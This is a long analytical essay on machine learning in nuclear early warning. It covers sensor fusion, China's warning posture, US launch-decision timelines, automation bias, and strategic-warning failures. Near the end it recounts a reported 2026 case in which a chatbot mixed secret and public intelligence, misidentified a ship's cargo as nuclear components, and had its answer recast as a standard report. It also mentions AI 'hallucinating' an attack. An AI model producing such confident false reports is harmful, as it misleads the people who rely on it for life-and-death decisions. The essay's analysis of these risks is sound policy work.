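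These gains partly depend on the sensors being independent, and fusion can reduce that independence. The figure of 900 is correct only if the two weak signals would have unrelated causes when there is no missile. If the same fault would produce both, the second adds almost nothing and the true figure stays close to 30. Directing a radar to a particular area may also make false confirmations more likely. If engineers lowered its detection threshold in that area and its false confirmations rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the chance that a confirmed alarm was real would fall from 66 to 16 per cent, even with no shared faults.

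### What a single verdict can hide

The most complete form of fusion is a model that takes in all the data and outputs one score. In principle, this could do better than any fixed rule. A model with the right probabilities would count the absence of a radar detection as evidence against an attack, which in the example cuts the odds of an attack about a hundredfold.

A trained model may not learn to give that weight to a sensor's failure to detect a missile. A radar detects nothing during the early part of a distant missile's flight, so in most recordings of real launches the satellite detects a missile and the radar does not. A model trained on these recordings could learn to rely on the satellite and largely ignore the radar. Its score would then appear to combine both sensors but would come almost entirely from the satellite.

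A single score also doesn't show whether the sensors agreed. This is the central objection to fusion in the Jamestown Foundation article on Chinese early warning. To use dual phenomenology, a command centre must be able to trace each detection to the kind of sensor that made it.

The model is also a new component that both sensors share, so a bad software update, a flaw in the training data or an unfamiliar situation would distort its processing of satellite and radar data together. Fusion software could therefore increase β while making each sensor's data more useful. Nobody has published an estimate of either effect in a warning system.

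### Three possible designs

Engineers can combine sensors without giving up separate checks.

| Design | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused verdict | One model reads all the data and gives one score | Finds the faintest missiles | One fault can look like agreement |
| Separate verdicts | Each sensor has its own program, and officers see the results side by side | Officers can see a disagreement | Misses signals too weak for either sensor alone |
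| Fused track, separate confirmation | Merged data locate and follow the missile, and each sensor's own program then reports whether it detects it | Keeps early tracking and makes disagreement visible | Needs more software and may not confirm faint missiles |

A fused track with separate confirmation looks best for warning of a nuclear attack. The confirming programs must receive data that branched off before the fusion software, just as the direct lines from the sensors in 1979 bypassed the computers that showed the false attack. They can use a position from the fused track to find the object they need to check, but they should keep their usual thresholds. Both programs could still make the same mistake if one contractor trained them on the same simulated missiles.

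With this design, some faint missiles would have a fused track but no confirmation. A government could reasonably use such a track to alert radar crews or move aircraft, because those steps can be reversed, and still require confirmation before considering a launch.

The American system in 2011 was close to this design, because Buckley fused the satellite data and the radars remained a separate check. Strategic Command's measures of its warning performance are censored, but Hayes believes they include how long it takes to get confirmation from a second kind of sensor. Relying on a fused assessment is easier to justify for theatre warning, where false alarms do little harm.

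### China's new satellites and radars

China is building much of its warning system now, so its engineers can include sensor fusion from the start. For decades it had little use for early warning. *Launch on warning*, a September 2026 analysis on the Polish defence-news site Defence24, explains that China stored its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate after an attack, so a few minutes' notice would have changed nothing.

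China describes its warning satellites as tests of communications technology. Cheng's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2025), a study for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* both count three. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* adds that China probably launched two more in 2024 and early 2025. The satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Defence24 warns that, with so few satellites, losing one could blind the whole system.

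Cheng lists large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, at five sites in China, from Xinjiang in the west to Heilongjiang in the north-east. Defence24 reports at least seven radars at six sites. In a policy brief, Baev (2026) finds that the Chinese radars do not resemble Russia's modern Voronezh radars, so there is little reason to assume that China copied Russian equipment and procedures.

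The Pentagon believes that China wants these sensors for an "early warning counterstrike", which it compares to launch on warning. In its 2025 report, it says that China probably made progress towards this in 2024, citing a December exercise in which Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession. It also estimates that China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles for this purpose. In *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, Korda (2026) writes that he and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists have not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to corroborate the loading, though he allows that the Pentagon may have other intelligence.

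Other specialists disagree about how far China has gone. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has the sensors, alerted missiles and command arrangements for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture but does not appear to have adopted one yet. Cheng thinks China is probably in the process of adopting one. They disagree mostly about the rules China's forces now follow, which outsiders can't observe, and much less about equipment.

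The Chinese government has not confirmed the Pentagon's claim. The government's recent arms control paper mentions improving "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" but goes no further, according to the Arms Control Association. Chinese sources conflict on whether launching a counterstrike before incoming missiles land would break China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, says it would not, but Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said in 2019 that it would.

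### Chinese research on fusion and false alarms

Chinese engineers have worked on reducing false alarms. The Jamestown article describes a 2021 paper on a method that combines several radar or sensor scans inside a "prediction gate", the area where a target's next position should fall. The method removes much of the random noise, because noise seldom appears in the right place several times in a row. Researchers connected with the air force's early-warning academy have reviewed why infrared satellites give false alarms and how to suppress them. They have also studied the radiation from objects in space that satellites could mistake for missiles.

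Other papers concern sensor fusion. Staff of military units linked to the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang designed a system that combines several sensors to recognise ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Papers from 2017 and 2018 use AI-assisted models to turn measurements from several sensors into one output. These papers may concern missile defence rather than nuclear warning, since missile-defence crews also have to recognise warheads quickly.

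The most ambitious claim concerns a "distributed early warning detection big data platform" that merges data from satellites, radars and optical sensors. Its developers say it can track up to 1,000 missiles at once, according to Interesting Engineering's *China deploys planetary defense prototype that can track 1,000 incoming missiles* (2025). Nobody outside China has verified this. The platform could merge data and still label each detection with its source, so the claim doesn't show which of the three designs China is using.

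### Does China require two sensors to agree?

In April 2026, Alex Lewis Richter and Makena Tom, students at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the Jamestown Foundation's journal *China Brief* that China's posture "likely lacks" dual phenomenology. They inferred this from publicly available Chinese writings and admit that nobody can judge it with high confidence.

Richter and Tom conclude that China probably prefers a technical solution to false alarms over a procedure that takes time. They base this on the research on sensor fusion, several Chinese analysts' hope that AI will separate real alarms from false ones, and China's emphasis on speed. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed attacks. More recently, a Chinese military publication praised a Rocket Force research director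 for removing security measures that slowed down command. According to Defence24, no Chinese equivalent of "dual phenomenology" appears in CNKI, China's main academic database.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the Pentagon, which writes that China's radars "probably can corroborate" an alert from the satellites. If so, Korda argues, the Chinese system would work much like the American and Russian ones, which rely on dual phenomenology (confirmation by two different types of sensor). But being able to check an alert does not mean that officers are required to. Korda's comparison with Russia also fits poorly with Podvig's account of the Soviet system, whose radars were too close to home to confirm an alert in time.

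Some Chinese texts also favour verification. The 2013 textbook allows a counterstrike only after "truly ascertaining" that the enemy has launched nuclear missiles, but it doesn't explain how to do this, and the 2020 edition drops the passage. According to Defence24, Chinese analysts have argued that China needs more sensors to confirm an attack with confidence. In 2021, a writer in the armed forces' newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, wrote in 2024 that higher nuclear readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely.

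The *China Brief* article makes a good case that Chinese engineers want fusion, but a weak one about launch rules. American commanders also call publicly for fusing warning data, yet the United States still uses dual phenomenology. The term's absence from CNKI is weak evidence too, because any such rule would be secret and might have another name. Cheng cautions that Chinese military texts do not necessarily reflect what the leaders think. Richter and Tom list signs that would change their minds, such as separate algorithms for each kind of sensor or evidence that fused results only advise commanders, but they have found few so far.

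The timing of an attack gives China a reason to rely on satellites alone. Chinese reports put the radars' range at about 4,000 kilometres, according to Defence24. A warhead covers that distance in roughly ten minutes, so in a flight of about 30 minutes, China would have only satellite data for about a quarter of an hour after the first alert. Any verdict from fusion software during that time would be based on one kind of sensor, without radar confirmation. If Chinese leaders waited for the radars, they would have ten minutes or less to decide before the first warheads landed near the radar sites, and perhaps a little longer before any reached silos deep inland. In one reported case, apparently an exercise, a Chinese missile brigade fired only a minute before the enemy warheads were due.

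## Would people catch a machine's mistake in the time they have?

If Russia launched land-based missiles at the United States, warning crews would have about three minutes to judge whether the attack was real, and the president would have perhaps seven to decide how to respond. People can catch a false alarm in that time only if they can examine the evidence and are willing to doubt the system that raised it. Machine learning could give them a little more time, but it could also make them less willing to doubt the system.

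### The minutes after a launch

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the steps of an American response to a Russian land-based attack. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of where software could help and does not come from Blair.

| Minutes after launch | Step | Could software shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A satellite detects the exhaust | Hardly |
| 1–4 | Crews report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Yes, by up to three minutes |
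| 4–9 | Officers reach the president and his advisers | A little |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options | Hardly |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and crews confirm the attack | Only the data processing |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | This is the time to be gained |
| 17–22 | The president proves his identity, the Pentagon sends the order and launch crews verify it | A little |
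| 22–27 | The silo missiles launch | No |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land | No |

The times are approximate, since Cortino and Murphy expect such steps to blur together in a real crisis. But if crews report medium or high confidence, officers call the president while the satellites are still the only evidence. Radar confirmation arrives two to seven minutes before the president has to choose.

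Published estimates of how long a president would have to decide differ. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives two or three minutes at best, while Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* quotes a figure of at most twelve. The gap may come mostly from different starting points. On Blair's timeline, a president who took the call at minute 5 would have twelve minutes until the deadline, and one who waited for the radars until minute 15 would have two.

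Fewer people may check the warning than the official arrangement suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the president would confer with the defence secretary, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers. Blair writes that some advisers fail to get on the line in time, both in exercises and in real events, and that the others only listen unless the president asks for their views. Under the 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed, crews polling other command posts about a regional missile warning should likewise expect no reply from some of them during real events.

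A missile from a submarine near the coast could land in 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. On Blair's timeline, silo missiles launch five to ten minutes after the president decides. To launch them all by minute 15, the president would have to decide by minute 5, when officers have only started trying to reach him. To launch even the first, he would have to decide by minute 10, as the briefing ends. An incoming missile may take a few minutes longer to reach the silos, which are far inland, but there would still be almost no time to examine the warning. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines would probably escape detection.

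### What faster software could save

Software could shorten the crews' first assessment more than any other step. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to work out whether it is a missile, so that operators can concentrate on credible threats.

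If such software cut the assessment from three minutes to one, the president could have nine minutes instead of seven. Reaching him takes up to five minutes, but that depends mostly on where he is and who answers the phone. General Cotton hopes to produce options in minutes rather than hours, but he seems to have a slower crisis in mind, because the briefing on options takes only a minute in Blair's timeline.

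Most of this gain would come before radar could confirm the satellite report, when extra time is least useful. If the conference started two minutes earlier, the president would have two more minutes with an unconfirmed report but no more time after radar confirmation, when his evidence is best. Officers could still use the earlier minutes to question the crews or look for an overlooked launch notice. Fused satellite data might also help the radars find the missiles slightly sooner.

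### Where the saved time might go

Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and the White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI would be "hugely beneficial" to early warning. He called the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he thinks only the decision to use nuclear weapons has to stay with the president. Horowitz and colleagues also wrote that automation, properly used, could give leaders more time in a crisis.

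Leaders might not use the time that software saves to think, and an opponent could eliminate that time by moving its weapons closer. A missile fired from near the coast arrives in about half the time of a land-based one, so the defender loses about 15 minutes, several times what software is likely to save. Glide vehicles also shorten the warning because radars detect them late.

A government could also use the time to prepare a launch. In Podvig's account, Soviet planners rejected launch on warning partly because their radars left too little time to confirm an attack. Anything that adds usable minutes weakens that objection. China seems to be an example, since it has moved towards launch on warning as it has built satellites and radars. Gebara (2026) called this a "policy shift" in a statement for a hearing of the US House of Representatives. China's extra warning time came from sensors,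 not AI, and it may have wanted the sensors because it had already decided to change its posture.

Horowitz and colleagues argue that the more a country fears losing its ability to retaliate, the more attractive it will find automation and the more risk it will accept. If they are right, the governments most eager to save time will often be the ones most likely to use the saved time for launching.

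Saving time may also mean removing a check. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional sergeant at the Buckley control station in 2028. He has always tested warnings against his sensor's settings and raw output, but a modernisation programme has introduced machine learning and cut off his access to the raw data. When the system reports a missile, he has under two minutes to evaluate the report and pass it on. A designer could easily keep the raw data on the screen. But if the software saved time by removing the sergeant's check, the president would have more time to consider a report that nobody had verified.

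### Gaining time by changing the plan

A change of policy could save far more time than software could. Brown and Lewis want the president to order the armed forces to plan on retaliating over days instead of within minutes, while keeping some forces on alert. They prefer this to physical measures such as removing warheads from missiles, which could lead to a race to reattach them during a crisis.

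Falcone and colleagues support "decide under attack", a proposal by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. The president would respond to a warning by ordering a delayed strike. The armed forces would carry it out even if he were killed or cut off, but he could cancel it if the warning proved false. The proposal also appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo missiles survive a Russian first strike, which weakens the case for haste.

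They also warn that an enemy might fake an attack convincingly enough to provoke the delayed order, then cut the president's communications so that he could not cancel it. They think this is unlikely because of the delay and because communication links would survive if there were no real explosions to damage them. The risk seems smaller than that of an irrevocable launch within minutes, although it would grow if the same cyberattack could reach both the warning and the communication systems.

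### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead a warning crew to pass on a false alarm, or to miss an attack because no alert sounded.

Missile warning encourages automation bias. Falcone and colleagues point out that attacks are so rare that the system will correctly report "no attack" almost all the time, which persuades operators that it is more accurate than it is. Its record on quiet days is very weak evidence that its alarms are accurate, and nearly all of them may be false. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

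The opposite error is to ignore a system because it has often raised false alarms. American officers held 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983, and none of the threats turned out to be an attack. Staff who sit through enough of these conferences may stop examining the evidence. Algorithm aversion is a broader term for rejecting automated advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the automation is known to be more reliable.

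Both errors have the same effect on a warning, which a version of Bayes' rule makes clear:

odds of attack after the officer's check = odds before × (share of real attacks the officer passes on ÷ share of false alarms the officer passes on)

A human check is useful when the officer responds differently to real attacks and false alarms. In the illustrative peacetime system, about 0.2 per cent of alarms were real. If an officer passed on 95 per cent of real attacks and 10 per cent of false alarms, about 2 per cent of the alarms passed on would be real. An officer who trusted the machine completely would pass on everything, leaving the share at 0.2 per cent. An officer who dismissed nine alarms in ten without looking would also leave the share unchanged, and would discard nine real attacks in ten.

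A better detector could therefore make officers less likely to dismiss a real warning but more likely to believe a false one. If machine learning cut false alarms from one every two years to one every 20, many officers would never see one in their careers, and an officer who did would have no earlier experience of the system being wrong.

### Experiments on people with AI advisers

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, each partly hidden, with seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.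 The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether the adviser was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge and experience of AI, then estimated how the score affected switching, holding other factors constant. People with the lowest scores switched 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with moderate scores and fell to 16 per cent among those with the highest. They conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. People also switched more often on aircraft that were harder to identify and less often if they had done well in practice.

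Participants followed a human adviser more often than an AI when both were described as well tested, but they followed the AI more often when it was described as still in testing and the human as still in training. They seem to have expected more of an unfinished machine than of an inexperienced person.

Switching is an imperfect measure of bias, however, because it also includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, little better than tossing a coin. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that has supposedly been extensively tested.

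In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets changed their answer in 14 per cent of the rounds with advice, against 23 per cent for the civilians. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the level of testing hardly affected the civilians. The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias, possibly because of their training, though they accept that they cannot prove the cause.

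The cadets' skill is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, so they had less need of advice. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used tools like ChatGPT. The result is encouraging for military training, but it doesn't separate the effect of training in AI from the effect of skill at the task.

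The cadets' sensible habit of trusting well-tested advisers could also mislead them in missile warning. An army would presumably call its warning software thoroughly tested, and that could be true for single launches. But nobody can test it on a nuclear attack, the event for which officers would most need to know how reliable it is.

Participants in both experiments also faced a new decision every few seconds, whereas a warning officer may wait years for a serious alarm. The experiments are useful evidence on how people weigh advice, but they reveal little about how well people stay alert or how they behave when millions of lives are at stake.

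### Three failures outside nuclear warning

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classified one as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in "identification friend or foe", the radio system aircraft use to show they are friendly. They also blame a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crews who accepted the classifications were therefore doing roughly what their organisation had taught them, and more alert crews might not have prevented the accidents.

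People can also make mistakes when the machine is right. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own judgement. This slightly overstates what Aegis did, since it supplied correct data more than a clear identification.

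The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, so the crew already expected an attack. The airliner had been in the air for about seven minutes, roughly as long as a president would have to deliberate in Blair's timeline. Telling crews to trust their instincts is not a reliable way to guard against automation bias, because this crew's instincts were wrong even though the data were right.

A person, not a machine, caused the false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. During a drill, an employee of the state's emergency management agency sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to telephones across the state. He later wrote that he had believed the attack was real. The recorded drill message had included the word "exercise", but also the phrase "this is not a drill". The military confirmed within minutes that there was no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to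 the same telephones, partly because it had no correction message ready. A North Korean missile would have arrived in about 20 minutes.

The error in Hawaii was easy to find, but cancelling the warning took a long time. A nuclear warning system needs a way to recognise false reports and a rehearsed way to withdraw them. The Hawaii alert went to the public and was not part of any launch procedure, but similar confusion has occurred with launch orders. Blair writes that he personally knows of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

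### What an officer would need in order to doubt the machine

Stanislav Petrov rejected the 1983 alarm because he could examine the satellite's picture, knew the system was new and could report his own judgement by telephone to the next command post. An officer using a trained model would need equivalents of all three.

First, the display must give the officer something to look at besides the model's score. Raw data that bypasses the software would serve this purpose, as it did in 1979. A written explanation of the score is a poor substitute. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs prompted people to verify the output independently, while simplistic or demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust.

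The officer could also judge the raw data before seeing the score. Participants in both experiments gave their own answer first, and most kept it. Neither experiment showed the advice first, so the effect of the order is unknown. Judging the data first would also take time from an assessment that lasts only three minutes.

Training could include simulated cases in which the model is wrong, so that officers experience a false alarm in training before they face one on duty. Engineers would need to run these simulations on a separate system, since simulated attacks on live screens caused the 1979 alarm. Instructors would also have to include cases where the model is right and the officer's instinct is wrong, or they might train people to repeat the Vincennes crew's mistake.

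Authority to doubt a warning is probably the hardest thing to give crews. In Blair's timeline, crews can report no, medium or high confidence, and medium is enough to bring in the president. An uncertain officer has an obvious reason to choose medium, because failing to report a real attack would be unforgivable, while a false alarm can be cancelled. Crews face similar pressure in regional warning. The 2011 instruction requires the Missile Warning Center to give users a "worst case" account of an event, though the center must also identify any information it knows to be false.

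A warning centre could counter this pressure by reporting the crew's confidence separately from the model's, so the president would know if the software reported high confidence and the crew reported none. The armed forces could also promise not to punish officers who honestly report no confidence, whereas Soviet investigators looked for someone to blame after the 1983 false alarm. Falcone and colleagues think a delayed-response policy would also help, because their fictional sergeant could report a warning at once and correct it later without fearing that the correction would come too late.

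Even an officer with good displays, training and authority can reject a false alarm only if something about it looks wrong. If the screens showed hundreds of missiles at the height of a crisis, and the model and a second sensor agreed, the officer could reasonably report high confidence.

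## Can AI cause a false warning before any missile is detected?

A false warning can begin in an intelligence report, days before there is a missile to detect. Strategic warning relies on signs such as troop movements, intercepted messages and photographs of bases. Most of these signs would appear before an attack, but they also appear for other reasons, so somebody has to judge why they have appeared. Armed forces already use AI to gather and summarise this kind of evidence. In 2026, American forces reportedly came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of an AI-assisted report about it.

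People learn that a launch warning was false within about half an hour, because no missiles land. A false strategic warning can last much longer, because people who expected an attack that doesn't come can decide that the enemy has postponed it or that their own precautions prevented it.

### RYaN and the search for signs of attack

The best-documented case predates modern AI. In 1981 the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, and the GRU, its military counterpart, began a programme called RYaN, from the initials of the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, feared that the United States was preparing a first strike, and officers abroad had to look for evidence of it. Much of what is known comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain and later published some of the instructions.

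In February 1983 Moscow told its intelligence officers in London to monitor how many cars were parked outside government buildings and how many windows were lit after working hours. They also had to watch for plans to evacuate officials, unusual contact with church leaders and bankers, and changes at blood donor centres, including the price paid for blood, although British donors are unpaid. Moscow wanted these reports quickly because it expected seven to ten days between a decision to attack and the attack itself.

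Collecting signs of war this way tends to produce false ones. East German intelligence files from later in the 1980s contain a list of 292 indicators. If each had a 5 per cent chance of looking unusual in a given fortnight for an innocent reason, about 15 would look unusual every fortnight. An officer who reported only those to Moscow would leave out the 277 that looked normal. According to Gordievsky, his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

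The KGB also used a computer model. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described it in a 1990 review, released in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted military, economic and political elements into one figure for Soviet strength, with American strength fixed at 100. Soviet officials thought their country was safe at 60 and in danger at 40, and by 1984 the figure had reportedly fallen to 45.

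The KGB's model measured Soviet strength relative to that of the United States and did not, strictly speaking, forecast an attack. Its users assumed that the United States would attack if the Soviet Union became weak enough. The KGB had no past American attack with which to test that assumption or set the model's weights. Anyone training a machine-learning model to predict a nuclear attack today would have the same problem.

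Historians disagree about how much danger RYaN caused. In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83 to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. During it, KGB headquarters sent urgent messages wrongly reporting an alert at American bases. The 1990 review concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles has argued that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent attack and that RYaN was still far from fully working. His account fits the lack of evidence that leaders came close to ordering a launch, but RYaN was already sending Moscow false reports.

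### Predicting a launch with machine learning

In June 2018, Reuters reported that the Pentagon had several secret programmes using AI to look for signs of a coming missile launch. The software searched satellite images and other data for mobile launchers, which crews can move and hide. One prototype focused on North Korea. The government wanted to more than triple one programme's budget, to $83 million.

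In July 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then head of NORAD, described experiments that used machine learning to detect changes in routine activity, such as the number of cars in a car park. He hoped that spotting such changes would give leaders days of notice instead of hours or minutes.

This is close to what the KGB's London officers did, but software could do it much better. A program that counts the cars every day learns how much the number normally varies, so it doesn't have to treat every busy evening as a sign of war. It can also record the days when nothing changed, which RYaN's officers had little reason to report.

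Working out why something changed is harder than detecting the change, so a false warning can come entirely from misinterpreting a correct detection. Suppose a country's mobile launchers leave their bases 200 times a year, nearly always for training, and a model detects every departure without error. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and each attack follows one departure, only about 1 detection in 200,000 precedes an attack. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes a hypothetical exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile launchers moving and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation for an attack.

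### Acting "left of launch"

Military planners use "left of launch" for attempts to stop a missile before it flies, by bombing the launcher, jamming its communications or sabotaging it with a cyberattack. The term refers to a timeline drawn from left to right, where anything before the launch is to its left. These attempts are attractive because a launcher on the ground is easier to destroy than a warhead in space, and because defenders have few interceptors. South Korea has such a plan, called Kill Chain, for striking North Korean missiles if an attack seems imminent.

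Striking a launcher because of a false prediction that it was about to fire would be far worse than starting bombers' engines on a false launch warning. The strike would itself be an attack, and the other side might respond with missiles it had not been planning to use. The attackers might also never discover their mistake, since a destroyed launcher leaves little evidence of whether its crew had been about to fire.

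The policy could also make a real launch more likely, because a government that knows an opponent may strike when it sees launch preparations has a reason to fire early in a crisis. If a cyberattack disabled part of a warning system as well as the missiles, officers might treat the lost sensor as a sign of attack, as NORAD could in a crisis.

Acting on a prediction is safer when the response is mild. If a launcher moves without explanation, a government could look again with another satellite or ask the other side what it is doing.

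### The Chinese ship in 2026

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported the clearest known example of AI error in military intelligence. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The article relies on four anonymous sources familiar with the incident.

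The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

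Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had helped to produce it and that the cargo had been wrongly identified. They called off the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

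No official has publicly confirmed any of this. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command, which supplied the original intelligence, did not respond to CNN. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has said what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot's answer was wrong. Retellings also differ on the number of sources. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* credits all four sources with the account of the aircraft and the boarding party, while Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the preparations for boarding to two.

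One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is a judgement about how China would have responded, and boarding a cargo ship need not lead to fighting. In 1993, American officials insisted that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. The incident led to a long diplomatic quarrel, though the United States was not at war with Iran at the time.

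The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. The chatbot probably sped up the 2026 error, as one of CNN's sources suggested, and made it harder to notice.

The incident is evidence about the kind of report on which strategic warning depends. A similar error could lead to an ordinary convoy being reported as an enemy moving warheads to its missiles. The incident is not evidence that AI would misread a launch, because it involved no missile-warning system, and CNN's account mentions no satellite alert, radar track or change in the readiness of nuclear forces.

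### How the report hid its source

The report's format helped the mistake spread. If the analyst had circulated a chatbot's answer, many officers would have asked what the answer was based on. The second use of AI made the claim look like a standard intelligence report, which Ynetnews describes as the kind of document that decision-makers usually treat as reliable. Readers could reasonably assume that an analyst had weighed the evidence in the usual way.

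The false alarm of June 1980 spread in a similar way, because the faulty messages had the form of real attack warnings. In both cases the receivers recognised the error by checking the source, which was the sensors in 1980 and the original intelligence in 2026. Officials in 2026 apparently had hours or days to do this, but they would have only minutes if a false report reached them during a launch warning.

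AI will probably draft more of the intelligence that reaches leaders. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported in April that the CIA had used AI to write a whole report, and that its deputy director, Michael Ellis, expected "AI co-workers" in all its analytic software within two years. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, these assistants are meant to draft assessments and verify findings. If the same model did both, it could repeat its own mistake when checking, although a different model working from the original evidence might well catch it. Ellis said people would still make the important decisions.

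The armed forces are also adopting these tools quickly. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, within five months. Different parts of the government use different tools, and people familiar with them told CNN that there was no single standard for checking the output. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* cites one source who said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Some intelligence officials said analysts were under pressure to produce reports faster. These claims, like the rest of the story, come from anonymous sources, and nobody has published an error rate for AI-assisted or ordinary reports.

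Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, said in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, while intelligence analysis was among its main priorities. If they are right, AI is more likely to affect a nuclear crisis first through intelligence analysis than through launch-detection software.

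### Deepfakes

An opponent or a third party could also deliberately supply false evidence, such as a deepfake (a realistic video, image or sound recording made or altered with AI). Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear policy specialist, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that a deepfake could persuade the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an enemy was about to strike first. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света*, a Bulgarian summary of the article, includes her examples. In 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his people to lay down their arms, and in 2023 another convinced some viewers that Vladimir Putin had announced a general mobilisation.

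She also fears that an AI intelligence platform could raise a false alarm about an enemy's mobilisation, and that AI interpreting early-warning data might "hallucinate" an attack. Digi24's *Apocalipsa deepfake și „halucinațiile” inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian summary, includes another of her examples, in which an American leader mistakes a Russian missile test for the start of a nuclear attack. American law does not require the president to consult anyone before ordering a launch, so one misinformed person could matter a great deal.

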